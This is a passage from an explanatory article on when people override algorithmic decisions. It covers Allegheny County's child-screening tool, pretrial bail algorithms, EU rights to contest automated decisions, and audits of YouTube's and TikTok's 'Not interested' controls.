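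The comparison also somewhat favours the screeners, because the hypothetical policy investigates every child in the tool's high-risk band. That is 58% of all children, more than the screeners chose. Investigating only the children with the mandatory label, about 26% of the total, would have given a gap of 11.7 points. At the screeners' rate of investigation, the tool's gap would probably be between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still well above 7.1.

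The corrected data did reverse another result. The tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it in the original analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the corrected one (48.4% against 50.4%), and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the tool's launch. Reports about Black children had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about 65%. Most of these reports carry the high-risk default, which screeners need a supervisor's approval to override. Making overrides harder therefore seems to have narrowed the gap where scores were highest.

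This is compatible with Stapleton and colleagues' result, because a tool can be more unequal than the people using it and still make their decisions more consistent. But the before-and-after comparison is valid only if no other change at the time affected Black and white families differently. The overall gap also widened again in later years, although the reduction among the highest scores lasted. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool.

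The benefit can also appear in low-risk cases. In a field experiment on another child-protection score, *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to the algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children.

### Bail recommendations and missing outcomes

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before the trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judge receives a report that scores the defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The report also recommends release, release with regular check-ins, or detention. It lists the factors behind the scores, along with details the algorithm does not use, such as a description of the charges.

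A pretrial services officer can recommend overriding the algorithm, but only with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The judge makes the final decision and often departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Supervisors in this city therefore control only what the judge reads, unlike those in Allegheny, who control the decision itself.

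By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. That gives researchers a clear standard for judging an override, but half of the evidence is missing. Suppose that an algorithm ranks 100 defendants by risk and would release the 80 with the lowest scores. A judge also releases 80, but chooses some different people:

| Group | Defendants | Misconduct |
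|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 70 | 10 |
| Only the judge would release | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Both would detain | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 13 committed misconduct, or 16.25%. The algorithm would have released 10 people whom the judge detained, and the court's records don't show how many of them would have committed misconduct. If one would have, the algorithm's rate is 11 out of 80, or 13.75%, and the judge did worse. If six would have, it is 16 out of 80, or 20%, and the judge did better.

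The judge may have detained these 10 people because of information that the algorithm did not have, such as a threat against a witness. Assuming that they would have behaved like the 70 people whom both would release treats any such information as worthless. Under that assumption, the algorithm's rate would be about 14.3%, and the judge would look worse.

A developer who wanted to improve the algorithm would face the same problem. The court finds out whether a judge was wrong to release someone against the recommendation, but not whether a judge was wrong to detain someone against it. Training a model only on released defendants can therefore correct some of its excessive caution, but it provides no direct evidence about the people whom judges thought too dangerous to release.

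Allegheny's outcome data are incomplete in a different way. If the county does not investigate a family, it can still see whether a court removes a child after a later report, but it cannot see harm that nobody reports. An investigation can also change the outcome, because help for the family may prevent a removal that the tool correctly predicted.

### How the researchers fill the gap

Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes by comparing judges. The court assigns cases almost at random, so the judges see similar defendants, but some release many more than others. The method has four steps:

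1. Take all the defendants whose score is at or below a chosen cut-off.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if judges released the whole group.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, and compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

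In the invented example, the group is the 80 people whom the algorithm would release. Suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of such people see misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 14%. Extending this trend to judges who release everyone gives a rate of 15%, or 12 of the 80 people. Ten of those 12 are already in the records, so about two of the 10 detained people would have committed misconduct. The judge's rate of 16.25% is then 1.25 percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

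A judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, even without being better at predicting it. Matching the release rates therefore separates a judge's skill from a preference for caution.

The main weakness is that the line extends beyond the data, since no judge releases everyone. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the line in other ways, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants. They also show that, without a comparison between judges, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could be doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

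### Which judges override well

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

A court could not identify the better judges from their override rates. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

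The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in how they use information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The court records also suggest that the weaker judges were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates.

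Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and a survey cannot establish that attending to mental health makes a judge more accurate. If it does, training might help more judges override well. Otherwise, a court could limit the discretion of judges who override badly, but it would first need enough cases per judge to identify them reliably.

Some overrides have little to do with the defendant's risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges who faced a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone against the recommendation risks more blame if the person then commits a crime.

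Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change how much a judge risks by making certain decisions. A low override rate may therefore partly reflect the protection judges get from following a recommendation.

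### Whether overrides change the tools

Allegheny County has published how often officials follow the high-risk default, so it must record whether they do. Supervisors review overrides when they happen. But Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners did not learn what happened to families after their recommendations, so they had little opportunity to improve. In 2024, the department's future tasks included giving screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken performance.

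That feedback will be hard to get right. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the county does not appear to assign reports to screeners at random, so it cannot simply copy the method from the bail study. A screener whose overrides turn out badly may have poor judgement or may have received harder cases.

The county has revised the tool several times. The first version included a model that predicted whether someone would report the family again. The department dropped that model because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Allegheny County DHS (2019) credits an independent evaluation with helping to prompt the second version, introduced in late 2018. The department also says that comments from frontline staff have influenced its rules for using the score, but some screeners felt that the county discounted their feedback. Its 2024 paper describes no step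 that feeds individual overrides back into the model. An override therefore changes what happens to one family, and it affects later cases only if the county decides to revise the tool or its rules.

The bail algorithm has also had several updates to reflect more recent defendants. Its developers tested it on people the court had released, so it has the blind spot described above. Angelova and colleagues studied a version the city used from 2016 until early 2020, when the pandemic stopped in-person interviews.

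Both kinds of tool remain in use. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that many states use algorithms to predict pretrial misconduct, while judges keep their discretion. In 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as support for screeners and supervisors, not a replacement for their judgement. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) give the third version, which dates from July 2019, as the most recent.

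## The right to contest a decision in European law

Under European Union law, as in Allegheny County and the bail courts, the people who use the system have the power to override it. The person affected by the decision can ask for an explanation and, in some cases, contest the decision.

### What each law provides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. It prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

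These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee sees an automated score but makes a real decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant cannot use it to contest a refusal. Adding a person who can override the system may therefore take away the affected person's right to contest the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*). An agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

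The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers systems that only advise a person. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. (Social media feeds fall mainly under another law, the Digital Services Act.) Three of its provisions matter here:

- Article 14(4) is about the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. The decision subject cannot make them use this power.
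- Article 86 gives many decision subjects a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies even if a person made the final decision, but it includes no right to have the decision reconsidered.
- Article 15(4) is about high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the system's later inputs. For example, a fraud model might send inspectors mostly to one district, receive more fraud reports from there as a result, and then rate the district as even riskier.

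Article 22 has applied since 2018, but most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
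| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are available. Articles 14 and 15 follow the new dates. It is less clear whether Article 86 does, because it is in a separate chapter on remedies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so people may not be able to use it before December 2027.

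### What has to change after a successful challenge

Suppose that a bank's software refuses a loan because the bank has wrongly recorded the applicant as unemployed. She contests the refusal and proves that she has a job. The bank could respond in three ways:

- Correct the decision: the bank grants this loan but leaves the record alone, so the software may refuse her next application for the same reason.
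- Correct the data: the bank updates her record, which also protects her next application.
- Correct the system: the bank finds that it imports employment records from a faulty source and repairs the import, which also protects applicants who never complained.

The provisions differ in which of these they require:

| Provision | Who can use it | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Decision subject | The text does not specify |
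| GDPR Article 16 | Anyone whose personal data are wrong | The data |
| AI Act Article 14(4) | Overseer | One output, if the overseer chooses to reverse it |
| AI Act Article 86 | Decision subject | Nothing |
| AI Act Article 15(4) | Nobody directly, since it is a duty on developers | The system, whether or not anyone has challenged it |

Freiesleben and colleagues quote the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call the right to contest "barely articulated" in the GDPR. A right to contest implies that someone must reconsider the decision, but Article 22(3) sets no standard for when they should reverse it.

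Article 16 of the GDPR requires an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data, and Article 19 generally requires it to report the correction to anyone it has given the data to. A correction can therefore affect later decisions by other organisations, but only decisions about the same person.

None of these provisions requires a bank to repair its system because one applicant has won a challenge. The closest is Recital 71 of the GDPR, under which organisations should correct the factors that lead to inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. But courts use recitals only to interpret a law, and a recital creates no duty by itself. The AI Act requires developers to monitor high-risk systems and correct any that break its rules, but a mistaken refusal does not prove that a system breaks them.

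Article 15(4) is meant to stop a system's bias from spreading through what it learns. It does not address the applicant's problem, which is that her correction does not carry over to other decisions. A model that never learns after release falls outside the provision, even if it repeats the same mistake every month.

### Systems that stay open to challenge

Some researchers want organisations to plan for people's objections before they build a system, an approach called contestability by design. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as keeping an AI system open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life. People could then question the system's purpose or data before it makes any decisions, instead of only appealing afterwards.

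*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal definition of contestability in which a challenge succeeds if it corrects the decision or changes the system, for example through a model update, a data revision or an audit. A bank could therefore meet this part of the definition by reversing every contested refusal, even if it kept making the same mistake.

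Moreira and colleagues also propose a score from 0 to 1 that combines eight properties. One of these, adaptivity, gives credit for lasting corrections: a system earns no points if it never changes after a challenge, one if it changes in response and two if it learns continuously. However, the score comes from a self-assessment questionnaire, so an organisation could earn much of it by having the right procedures, even if few people manage to use them. They also warn that individual complaints may not fix a widespread problem unless someone collects and compares them.

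These proposals include little about what the people subject to a decision want. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Their example was a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into operation. After a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, the system estimates the probability that the owner is renting it out illegally, and officials decide whether to investigate.

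Each participant read an invented letter accusing them of illegal renting. It threatened a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw a description of the system and a list of the factors behind their own result, such as "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter +2.5".

All the participants wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but they could not learn from the list what they had done wrong or how to fix it. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked. Some participants wanted to question the system itself, but only in the case where it had flagged them for renting out a home they had never rented out. It is hard to prove that something did not happen, so challenging the method may be the best defence left.

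Participants generally wanted a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party to help them. They thought it unfair to have to correct the AI's mistakes at all. One wanted officials to contest the AI's result before sending any letter, which would mean overriding the system on behalf of the person affected.

Another participant suggested that the city should contact people before issuing a warning and, if the system had made a mistake, stop it from flagging the same person again. Few legal provisions require this much. A permanent block would also protect someone who began renting illegally a year later. As a narrower correction, the city could record that it had checked a particular report and found it false, so that the same evidence could not trigger another warning.

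Some participants thought challenges to the system itself would work better if people acted together. A group could compare cases and notice patterns that no single owner could see, such as the system repeatedly flagging one street. It could then push for a correction that applies to everyone.

The interviews are better evidence of what people might ask for than of how many would ask. All 21 participants had a university degree, none was facing a real penalty, and a few said they would not have read the description of the system outside the interview.

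### Grounds for overturning a refusal

A right to contest a decision is of little use to people who cannot show that it was wrong. Many researchers have hoped that explanations of AI decisions would help people show this, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the common kinds of explanation give too little reason to overturn a decision.

Their argument starts from the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and approves an application if the probability of repayment is above a threshold, τ. Three things can then come apart:

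- The actual decision: the bank approves if its model's estimate, calculated from the facts on record, is above τ.
- The decision that the facts justify: the bank should approve if the true probability of repayment, for people with these facts, is above τ.
- The decision that turns out right: the bank should approve if this person would in fact repay.

An applicant has a case if the actual decision differs from either of the other two decisions. A bank committed to its own standards should then reverse the refusal. By design, the argument does not cover other objections, such as that the standard is unfair or that the model discriminates.

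Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a set of German credit records, in which an applicant was refused a loan of 1,344 but the model would have approved a request for 1,382. A statement like this, which describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, is called a counterfactual explanation. This one looks absurd because asking for more money should not make someone a safer borrower.

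LIME is a method that estimates how each fact raises or lowers the model's result for cases like this one. Its estimates confirmed the oddity that a larger loan counted in the applicant's favour.

Even so, this does not prove that the refusal was wrong. If two almost identical applications deserve the same decision, the model decided one of them wrongly. But the mistake may be the approval at 1,382, in which case the bank was right to refuse 1,344. The explanation shows that the model makes an error near the applicant's case, but most models make some errors. The researchers reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method for finding a set of facts that almost guarantees the model's decision.

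The example is extreme. The researchers chose the refused applicant whose decision needed the smallest change to reverse. They also used a deliberately overcomplicated model that was right in 68% of test cases. Since 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The logical point does not depend on the model's quality, but people refused by a better model may rarely receive such a strange explanation.

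Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. They do not test these kinds of evidence on this applicant, so the details that follow are invented.

#### Equally good models that disagree

A bank could train 100 models in the same way and to the same standard, varying only choices such as the random starting point. Suppose 60 of them refuse an applicant and 40 approve. A model picked at random has a 40% chance of being wrong if refusal is justified and a 60% chance if approval is justified, so the chance of error is at least 40% either way. In general, the chance of error is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares.

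The disagreement shows that the result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case again. It does not show which decision is right, or that there is a 40% chance that her refusal was wrong. The calculation applies to picking a model before anyone knows what it has decided. If refusal is justified, the 40 mistaken models are the ones that approved, and the bank's model is not among them.

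#### Wrong input values

If the bank's record shows the applicant as unemployed, she can prove that she has a job and ask what result the model would give with the correct information. If the result would be approval, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. A factual error is the strongest of the three grounds, and correcting the record also makes the result last.

To use it, applicants need to see the data the bank holds about them and try a limited number of alternative values. The researchers acknowledge that this access could expose commercial secrets. It might also show dishonest applicants which false answers would succeed, although they would still have to prove any correction to their record.

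#### Overlooked evidence

The record may be accurate but leave out something important, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The researchers call this missing information overruling evidence and compare it to the earlier drafts of an essay that a student accused of cheating produces. They support its use with a theorem that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker always estimates probabilities perfectly.

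The theorem as stated holds for a threshold of 50%, but it can fail for others. Suppose a bank requires an 80% probability of repayment and knows only that each of 100 applicants has an 81% chance. It approves them all and is wrong about 19. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have a 62% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, but 31 of those people would have repaid, so it makes 31 mistakes instead of 19.

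The new evidence still helps the bank by its own standards. A threshold of 80% makes sense if a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one. The 19 bad loans would then cost 76 units and the 31 missed good ones only 31. More evidence still leads to better decisions, but only in the sense that they cost the decision-maker less, and more people may be wrongly refused as a result.

An appeal also differs from the situation the theorem describes because applicants choose what to submit and will usually leave out anything that counts against them. A reviewer has to allow for this, and there may be no model for working out how much weight to give a new contract. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate.

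Reversing a decision because of overlooked evidence normally affects only that case. It would affect later decisions if, for example, a bank started asking every applicant about signed job contracts.

The researchers argue that Europeans may already have legal rights to all this evidence. In their view, the GDPR's right to express a point of view should let people submit new facts, and its right to an explanation should cover disagreement between models and the chance to try other inputs. A bank could contest this academic reading, especially the idea that it must train many extra models.

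### Whether human oversight protects people

Both laws assume that a person can catch what a machine gets wrong. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people who oversee an AI prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany:

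1. The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. They did sums against the clock, to represent work, and played a game in which they could return borrowed money, to represent a loan.
2. The researchers trained models to predict the applicants' results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left both out.
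3. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers told the professionals whether their AI took account of gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, they followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one.

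| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

The generic AI therefore reversed the professionals' bias on gender, and the fair AI removed it. But the professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI every time, so those with the generic AI had a financial reason to discriminate.

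Gaudeul and colleagues had also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. The researchers conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to follow these preferences. However, the preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as with none, so the fair AI neither increased nor reduced discrimination based on them.

The results are a serious problem for Article 14, because the professionals had the power to override, knew about the risk of discrimination and still did not prevent it. The results are weaker evidence about the right to contest under Article 22, because the professionals saw six facts about each applicant and never heard from the applicants. A reviewer handling a complaint also has the complainant's reasons and perhaps new evidence, which could make mistakes easier to see.

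Overseers do not always fail in this way, as the smaller racial gap in the Allegheny screeners' decisions showed. Unlike the professionals, the screeners could base an override on information from callers and records.

A person's involvement can also make a process seem fairer without making it more accurate. A survey experiment in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) found that explanations and the chance to appeal made people rate parts of the process as fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. A later study in the same dissertation found that human intervention improved perceived fairness. Both studies measured people's opinions of the process, so they cannot show whether a reviewer would have corrected a wrong decision.

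In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals from the Commission's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations check overrides for bias, let overseers add information that the AI lacks, and use overseers' feedback to improve the system. The checks would have to come first, or the system would also learn the overseers' preferences about gender and nationality.

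## The "Not interested" button on YouTube and TikTok

Someone who dislikes a recommended video can press "Not interested" and move on, which takes less time and effort than contesting a loan refusal. This overrides one recommendation, but many people who use the button also want to see fewer videos of the same kind. For them, it works only if it also changes later recommendations.

YouTube and TikTok keep their recommendation algorithms private, so researchers have to test the button from outside. In these tests, called audits, they use real or simulated accounts to send signals to the platform and record which videos it recommends next.

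### How a feed combines signals

A feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders for each user. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, relies heavily on implicit signals, such as how long someone watches a video. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok has told users the best way to shape this feed is to use the app. Explicit signals, such as likes and "Not interested", are much rarer because many people never press the button, while every video they watch or skip produces an implicit signal.

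Whether later viewing can outweigh a press of "Not interested" depends on how much weight the feed gives each signal, which neither company publishes. In an invented example, a feed adds one point to a topic's score each time the user watches a video about it and subtracts three points for each press. A user who has watched 20 cooking videos has a cooking score of 20. Five presses reduce it to 5, but watching ten more cooking videos raises it to 15.

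A different feed could treat pressing the button as a rule and show no cooking videos until the user lifts the ban. The button could look the same in both feeds, so the user would have to work out from later recommendations what pressing it did.

The companies describe their controls only briefly. The Ukrainian news site Mezha reports YouTube's explanation of its two main buttons. According to Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, YouTube also suggests deleting videos from the watch history but does not explicitly recommend the dislike button for changing recommendations.

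| Control | Where users find it | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, "Not interested" | A menu on the recommended video | Removes that video |
| YouTube, "Don't recommend channel" | The same menu | Stops recommendations from that channel |
| YouTube, remove from watch history | The watch history page | Helps users manage recommendations |
| TikTok, "Not interested" | The "Share" menu, or a long press on the video | Adjusts the feed |

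TikTok also lets users refresh the For You page or block content that contains chosen keywords.

### What happened to Mozilla's volunteers

Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, published in 2022, describes an experiment in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal: "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", a dislike or a removal from the watch history. In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth group did not see it.

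Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which explains the method, defines a bad recommendation as any later recommendation similar to a video the person had rejected. Research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos to decide whether they were similar, and a machine-learning model estimated the answer for the rest. The trade news site Tubefilter (2022) gives the rates behind Mozilla's headline results:

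| What the button did | Rate of bad recommendations | Share of bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The last column compares each group with the group whose button did nothing. For the channel button, the rate fell by 17 percentage points from 39%, a relative drop of a little over two-fifths. Tubefilter describes the 39% as a share of participants, but Mozilla's method counts pairs of videos. The headline rates come from pairs at high risk of being similar, so the 39% is not the share of unwanted videos in an ordinary feed.

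Mozilla gives the example of a volunteer who rejected a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. The extension removed the video from the volunteer's watch history. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending videos with almost identical titles about other people's medical disasters, and it also recommended the rejected video again. Another participant complained, "The algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long."

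YouTube objected to how Mozilla defined similar videos. A spokesperson said its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, Mezha reports. If "Not interested" is meant to remove only one video, a recommendation for a different video on the same subject doesn't show that the button is broken. Mozilla acknowledges that a single press perhaps should not suppress a whole topic.

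The reply is a reasonable defence of the button, but it also confirms that these controls offer no direct way to reject a topic. This limitation matters more to someone who finds a whole category of videos distressing than to someone bored by cookie dough videos.

### Forty rounds of rejection

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same buttons in August 2022 with 140 simulated users, of which 139 completed the test. Each account followed a script:

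1. Watch 40 videos on one of four topics: the far-right movement known as the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the American political right.
2. Record the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a playing video.
3. Carry out one strategy for removing the topic 40 times.
4. Record the recommendations again.

Each account using the "Not interested" strategy looked on the homepage for a video on its topic, rejected the first one it found and refreshed the page. If it found none, it only refreshed the page. Each account could reject up to 40 videos.

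| Strategy | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% |
| Open recommended videos and dislike them | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

"Not interested" reduced videos critical of religion from 42% of the homepage to 2%, and alt-right videos from 18% to none. It was least effective for political left videos, which fell from 28% to 10%. Each percentage comes from only 50 recommendations, and recommendations also changed a lot for accounts that did nothing, so the exact ranking of the strategies is uncertain. But only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" statistically significantly reduced videos on all four topics.

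The channel button worked as described. After the accounts used it, at most 2% of their homepage recommendations were on-topic videos from channels they had rejected. Most of the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels. Mozilla would have counted many such videos as bad recommendations if they resembled the rejected one, so its figure of 43% is compatible with this result.

"Not interested", in contrast, seems to have done more than YouTube claimed. It also removed most videos from channels the accounts had never rejected. Repeated presses appear to change YouTube's estimate of what the user wants, though YouTube may not filter topics outright.

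None of the strategies had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues suggest that these recommendations depend more on the video that is playing than on anything the user did earlier. They measured this only while a video on the unwanted topic was playing, so the result applies only to people who keep watching the topic after rejecting it.

### Why 11% and 88% can both be right

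The two figures for "Not interested" measure different things because Mozilla studied real people who occasionally rejected a video, while Liu and colleagues used simulated users that did little except reject videos.

| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Volunteers who used YouTube as they liked | Accounts that followed a script |
| Rejections | About 5 per person who rejected anything | Up to 40 per account |
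| What counted against the button | A video similar to the rejected one | A video from any channel on the topic |
| Where the recommendations appeared | Homepage and beside playing videos | Homepage only, for the 88% |
| Comparison | A group whose button did nothing | The same accounts before they began rejecting videos |

The 6,147 Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected 30,314 in total, or about five each. They could also keep watching videos similar to those they had rejected, which would send YouTube the opposite signal. The simulated users never reversed their choices in this way.

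Much of the difference may come from where the recommendations appeared. For recommendations beside a playing video, Liu and colleagues found an average reduction of 9% after "Not interested", which could be due to chance. If a person got 80% of their unwanted recommendations beside videos and 20% on the homepage, reductions of 9% and 88% would average about 25%, even after 40 rounds of rejection. With only five presses, the overall reduction could easily be smaller.

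A user who keeps pressing the button can therefore probably remove most videos on a topic from their YouTube homepage, but a single press does little. Neither study varied the number of presses, so they do not show how many are needed.

Many people don't know they have this option. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and weighted the answers to match the age and gender of the country's adult YouTube users.

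| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rated effectiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Remove from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The usage column includes only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and only those who had used the control rated it. The best-known button was the one its users found least useful, and 44% of people did not know about "Not interested". That share may be higher in reality, because the researchers left out people who answered "not sure".

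People rated the channel button higher than "Not interested". This rating agrees with Mozilla's results but not with the homepage test. People may have rated it higher because they can easily check whether a channel has disappeared but can only guess whether a vague category of videos has become rarer.

Making the button easier to find might help. Liu and colleagues report that Mozilla's volunteers were more than twice as likely to reject videos when each video had a clear button on it. A platform cannot assume that people who never press "Not interested" are satisfied, since many may not have found the button.

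### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Mozilla's volunteers had different histories and habits, which made it hard to isolate the effect of one button. Kaplan and colleagues solved this problem on TikTok by cloning accounts. They recorded the data the mobile app sent to TikTok while videos played on one account, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. This gave the new account the same viewing history. In a test, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than new accounts that weren't clones.

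The researchers could then give identical accounts different instructions and compare their feeds. They studied cooking, fitness and sports betting in three phases of 200 videos each:

1. Build an interest. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through the For You page, watching every video on the topic and skipping the others after two seconds at most.
2. Reject the topic. The researchers made four clones of the account. Two skipped everything, while the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
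3. Return to the topic. One account from each pair carried on as before. The other began watching videos on the topic again.

TikTok's feed adapted quickly in the first phase. Cooking and sports betting each rose to 44.5% of the feed, and fitness rose to 38%. For an account that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and each of the other topics made up 1.5%.

Before running the full experiment, Kaplan and colleagues did a smaller test to see whether rejecting videos had any effect. It covered only cooking, with two cloned accounts for each behaviour:

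| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cooking videos cut their share of the feed by about half, and pressing "Not interested" cut it by 84%. After accounts used the button, their feeds contained no more cooking videos than those of accounts with no interest in cooking, as far as the test could measure. A language model classified the videos from their descriptions and missed about a fifth of cooking videos in a check against human judgements. The true shares were therefore probably somewhat higher, but the error should have affected all three groups similarly.

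In the full experiment, the researchers ran the second phase five times for each topic. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs. The other five runs showed no clear difference. The button generally worked even though these accounts had watched the videos just before rejecting them, which signals interest.

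### When someone starts watching again

Kaplan and colleagues compare two otherwise identical accounts, one that has gone back to watching a topic and one that is still rejecting it. They call it a relapse when the first account receives significantly more videos about the topic than the second.

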